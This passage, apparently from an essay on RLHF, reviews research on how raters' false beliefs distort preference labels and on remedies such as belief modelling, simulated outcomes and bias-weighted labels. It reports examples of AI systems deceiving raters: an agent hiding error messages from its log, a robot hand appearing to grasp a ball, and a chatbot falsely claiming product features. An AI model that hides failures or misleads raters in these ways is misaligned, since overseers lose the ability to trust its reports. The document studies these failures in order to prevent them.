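*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies raters who are mistaken about what an AI system did. In one example, an agent installs software and the rater sees only a log, from which the agent can hide error messages. If the log doesn't mention a program, the rater can't tell whether the agent never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the errors.

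In their model, the rater assigns a probability to each sequence of events that could have produced the log, and judges the log by the probability-weighted average of their values. Suppose the rater values a visible failure at −5, a hidden failure at −6, and skipping the program at 0. If the rater thinks a silent log has a 20 percent chance of coming from a hidden failure and an 80 percent chance of coming from a skipped program, its average value is 0.2 × (−6) + 0.8 × 0 = −1.2. The rater therefore prefers it to a log with a visible error, and RLHF rewards the agent for hiding failures even though a hidden failure is worse than a visible one.

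Lang and colleagues define two ways such training can go wrong. In deceptive inflation, an agent looks better than the best possible agent because raters overestimate it more. In overjustification, an agent gives up real value so that raters underestimate it less, for instance by filling the log with details nobody needs. Lang and colleagues prove that the agent that looks best must show at least one of these faults if the events fully determine what the rater sees, that agent isn't actually best, and the best agent doesn't look best.

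A learner with an accurate model of raters' beliefs can correct for some of this. In four simulated settings, ordinary RLHF never found the best behaviour, while a version given the rater's beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback in that setting didn't fully determine the rater's values. This ambiguity can arise when two events look the same. If a rater thinks they are equally likely, valuing them at 6 and 0 produces the same feedback as valuing them at 0 and 6. Without this ambiguity, small errors in the learner's model of the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the values it infers.

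Real raters make mistakes of this kind. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* describes an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand meant to grasp a ball. They sometimes gave the hand good ratings when it was only in front of the ball, because from the camera's angle it seemed to be holding the ball.

### Modelling what raters believe

People are unlikely to assign probabilities to every possible sequence of events. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* therefore assumes that raters think in terms of features, such as whether a program is valid or has a security flaw. Each output has true features and features that the rater believes it has. The rater's score is the sum of the believed features, each multiplied by how much the rater values it.

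For example, suppose a rater gives a valid program a score of 2 and a valid program with an obvious flaw a score of −3. A third program is valid but has a flaw that the rater misses, so it also gets 2. A learner that assumes the rater notices every flaw will fit the average of the two flawed programs' scores and estimate that a flaw lowers the score by 2.5 points. A learner that accounts for which flaws the rater noticed will correctly estimate a drop of 5 points and lower the third program's value to −3.

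This works because the rater noticed at least one flaw. If raters never notice flaws, their scores contain no information about how much they dislike flaws, and a learner could even infer that they like them. More generally, the learner can recover the rater's values if the true features of every possible output are a weighted sum of the features that the rater believed the scored outputs had.

The same arithmetic would apply to Clara if one feature measured how much an answer improves the reader's chance of recovery. A learner given both her estimate that the blanket adds 10 points and the true figure of 0 could infer that she values recovery and give the blanket answer no credit for improving it, but her labels contain neither number.

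The paper also shows that the learner's model of the rater doesn't have to be exact. It only has to be able to represent everything that the rater's real beliefs and values could produce, without leaving any ambiguity. The paper suggests building such a model from a capable language model. The language model's internal representations would supply the true features, and the same language model, prompted to think like a typical human evaluator, would supply the believed ones. This proposal is untested, and it would help with false causal beliefs only if the language model represented both the real effect and the rater's mistake. If its internal representations reflected Clara's belief about warmth instead of the real effect, the two lists of features would match and her mistake would go uncorrected.

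### Feedback after simulated consequences

Another approach is to show raters the outcome, so that they don't have to predict it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLHS* that when people rate a conversation as soon as it ends, a chatbot can earn better ratings by raising their expectations, whether or not those expectations are realistic. Their method simulates what the user would do next and what would result, and the rater gives feedback only after seeing both. The simulator can generate the outcome without using the conversation, so exaggerated claims by the chatbot don't make the outcome look better.

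Liang and colleagues' main test was a shopping task. A user needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and has to ask the chatbot about three options. A purchase without the feature has a utility of −1, buying nothing has 0, and a suitable purchase has up to 1, depending on the price. The language model Llama-3.1-70B acted as both rater and simulator. They collected 11,000 comparisons for this task and 11,000 for each of two others, recommending restaurants and advising on courses.

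When the chatbot in the shopping task was trained on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose but true utility fell below zero. In one example, the trained chatbot falsely stated that two products had 8K resolution. When training used feedback given after simulated outcomes, both satisfaction and utility rose.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use chatbots trained in each way.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after simulated outcomes |
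|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost the same, so people could hardly tell which chatbot was misleading them until they learned the outcome. The study is good evidence that feedback given after people learn the outcome reduces misleading sales talk. It is weaker evidence about false causal beliefs, because the participants tested chatbots that were already trained and didn't supply the training labels. The outcome also depended on whether a product had a feature, which can be checked in its specifications, rather than on a disputed causal effect.

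For a question about colds, the simulator would need to predict correctly how blankets affect a cold. Liang and colleagues argue that an inaccurate simulator is acceptable because its errors don't depend on the chatbot's output, so the chatbot has no incentive to distort them. That addresses exaggeration, but the simulator's own errors remain.

Suppose that 60 percent of people recover within a week with or without a blanket, but the simulator reflects Clara's belief and makes 70 percent of them recover with one. For each answer, a rater sees one simulated patient who followed it. The rater prefers the answer whose patient recovered, and chooses at random if both or neither did. The answer recommending a blanket then wins 55 percent of comparisons, however many the laboratory collects. With an accurate simulator, it would win 50 percent. The raters' own beliefs about blankets don't change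 either figure, as long as they judge only by the outcomes.

Even accurate outcomes can mislead raters if they see only patients who followed the advice. Most people with colds would recover anyway, and the experiments on illusions of causality suggest that people would give the advice some of the credit. Raters should therefore also see what happens to similar patients who didn't follow it. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that simple simulations may not capture complicated, long-term causal relationships.

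### Lowering β for suspect labels

A laboratory could also keep its labels but give less weight to the ones it suspects. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, have a language model act as a judge and estimate the probability D that the rater's chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. They then set β separately for each label:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

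The threshold θ is the value of D at which β is one half, and k determines how sharply β changes near θ. In the larger experiment, θ was 0.4 and k was 30, so a label with D = 0.3 had a β of 0.95 and one with D = 0.5 had a β of 0.05. With settings like these, the method is close to deleting the labels that the judge rates as suspect.

Horter and colleagues used two datasets, BRU and part of CogBias. BRU has 205 multiple-choice questions about eight biases, including the gambler's fallacy and the sunk cost fallacy. The part of CogBias has about 29,000 cases covering 29 biases. Most of these biases are not about cause and effect. The regression fallacy comes closest, since it can lead people to credit a treatment when unusually bad symptoms ease on their own.

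Horter and colleagues reduced each question to a choice between a correct answer and a biased one. They constructed the preference labels without human raters, making three labels that favoured the biased answer for every one that favoured the correct answer. They then trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train a language model.

| Training | Correct answers, CogBias | Correct answers, BRU |
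|---|---|---|
| β = 1 for every label | 1.8% | 9.9% |
| β set by the judge | 67.6% | 49.2% |

Other fixed values of β and random values did about as badly as β = 1. The language model had answered 42.4 percent of the CogBias questions correctly before this training, so the method improved its accuracy even though most of the labels were wrong. The method also beat the untrained model by 8.3 points on BRU, but this difference wasn't significant with only 21 test questions. Training with the judge on CogBias had no significant effect on accuracy in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

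Horter and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they say that the system learned without privileged information about the biases. For CogBias, they used 20 annotated examples of each bias (580 in all) to find the biases on which the judge was systematically wrong, and they reversed its scores for those biases. They also chose θ and k using questions with known answers.

In another of their experiments, judging whether the chosen answer was biased helped more than judging how likely a BRU question was to provoke a bias. The trained model got 54.6 percent of answers right when the judge scored only the chosen answers, but 9.4 percent, no better than with a fixed β, when it scored only the questions.

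### The three-to-one limit

A short calculation explains why lowering β for every label doesn't help. Let g be the reward of the biased answer minus the reward of the correct one. With three labels for the biased answer and one for the correct answer, training the reward model minimises

loss = −3 log σ(β_b g) − log σ(−β_c g)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), β_b is the β of the labels that favour the biased answer, and β_c is the β of the label that favours the correct one.

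If both equal β, the loss is smallest when σ(βg) = 3/4, so g = (ln 3)/β. With β = 1, the reward model scores the biased answer higher by ln 3, or about 1.1, regardless of the number of labels. Lowering β for all the labels increases the fitted gap, to about 11 at β = 0.1, because a lower β represents noisier raters, and it takes a larger difference in reward for 75 percent of them to agree.

If the two β values differ, the slope of the loss at g = 0 is (β_c − 3β_b)/2. The loss has a single minimum, which lies on the side of the correct answer only if this slope is positive. This requires the correct labels to have more than three times the β of the biased ones.

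| Case | β for biased labels | β for correct labels | Fitted advantage of the biased answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 1 | 1 | +1.1 |
| All labels downweighted | 0.1 | 0.1 | +11 |
| Biased labels at half weight | 0.5 | 1 | +0.6 |
| Biased labels at one third | 0.33 | 1 | 0 |
| Judge gives D = 0.5 to the biased answer, 0.3 to the correct one | 0.05 | 0.95 | −2.6 |
| Judge has them the wrong way round | 0.95 | 0.05 | +4.9 |

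A real reward model learns from many questions at once, so the average β of each kind of label across similar questions matters. Suppose β is always close to 0 or 1, and the judge is right about a share q of the questions. The average β is then about q for correct labels and 1 − q for biased ones. If there are three biased labels for every correct one, the correct labels outweigh them only when q is greater than 3(1 − q), which means above 75 percent. With five biased labels for every correct one, q would have to be above 83 percent.

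Horter and colleagues' results fit this fairly well. The judge was more than 85 percent accurate on 21 of the CogBias biases, and the trained model scored over 80 points higher on each of these than with β = 1. On the four biases where the judge was less than 55 percent accurate, the gain was at most 1 point. With five biased labels to one, overall accuracy fell from 67.6 to 53.5 percent.

They also argue that the method tolerates an unreliable judge. They added noise to the judge's scores until it was right only 57 percent of the time, and found that its correct verdicts still separated the two values of β by more, on average, than its mistakes did. But they only recalculated β and didn't retrain the model. With three biased labels for every unbiased one, a judge this inaccurate would probably leave the biased answer ahead.

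So downweighting works only if something other than the labels shows which answer is wrong. For some biases, the answer itself is enough. For example, many people think that a woman named Linda is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible. But the wording of the blanket answer doesn't show that blankets don't cure colds. A judge would need medical evidence to know that, and a judge that shared Clara's belief would lower the β of the accurate minority, as in the last row of the table.

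A judge that knows the right answer could supply the label itself. Horter and colleagues compared their method only with fixed and random values of β, so their results don't show whether the raters' labels added anything to the judge's verdicts. They expect language models to find it easier to recognise a bias than to avoid it. This has some support, since the calibrated judge identified the biased answer in 82 percent of pairs, while a closely related model answered only 42 percent of the questions correctly.

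### Training raters, asking for beliefs and showing outcomes

The most direct alternative is to correct raters' beliefs before they label anything. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about the model's known limitations and showing them examples of its current behaviour between rounds of training. They warn that the examples must be representative, because hiding the model's failures would manipulate the raters. Raters judging advice about colds could similarly be given a summary of the relevant trials. Correcting beliefs first can prevent the error in every later label, but the laboratory has to know in advance which beliefs are false. General training in scientific method doesn't require that knowledge, but it gave only partial protection against illusions of causality.

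A laboratory could instead ask raters for their beliefs as well as their preferences. Clara would say which answer she prefers and, separately, how many more people in every 100 she thinks would recover if they used a blanket. If she prefers the blanket answer 73 percent of the time and expects 10 more recoveries, the learner can infer that each extra recovery is worth 0.1 units of reward to her. If a trial later finds no effect, the learner can replace her 10 with 0 and predict that, with correct beliefs, she would choose each answer half the time.

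With this approach, nobody needs to know the truth when the laboratory collects the labels. It takes more of the raters' time, though, and some may adjust their estimates to justify a choice they have already made. It also depends on raters' preferences being based on the beliefs they state. Ambuehl and Huang's results suggest asking raters for numbers rather than causal graphs.

Showing raters outcomes avoids having to ask for their beliefs, but the outcomes have to be collected or simulated. Real outcomes are slow to collect, since a cold lasts a week and advice about pensions may take decades to prove right or wrong. Simulated outcomes are only as accurate as the simulator. If trials have already measured an effect, showing raters the results is probably the simplest solution. Otherwise, recording raters' beliefs at least makes it possible to correct the labels later.

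### Evidence from real raters

There appears to be no published study of how false causal beliefs affect the labels of real raters who compare language models' answers. Lang and colleagues used simulated raters, and Horter and colleagues constructed their labels. The real people in the other experiments judged driving clips or used shopping chatbots. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* cites a study by Wen and colleagues in which language models misled people who had limited time or expertise, but those people were wrong about whether an answer or a program was correct, not about causal effects.

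The size of the problem is therefore unknown. The psychological experiments suggest that many raters will overrate popular remedies. But raters may choose mostly by clarity or tone, or look up the facts, in which case false causal beliefs would decide few labels. A laboratory could measure the effect by giving raters pairs of answers to questions that randomised trials have settled, with one answer in each pair popular but wrong. If three quarters of the labels favoured the popular answer, a reward model fitted to them with β = 1 would score it about 1.1 higher than the other. The laboratory could then check how much of that gap remained with labels from raters who had first read the trial results.
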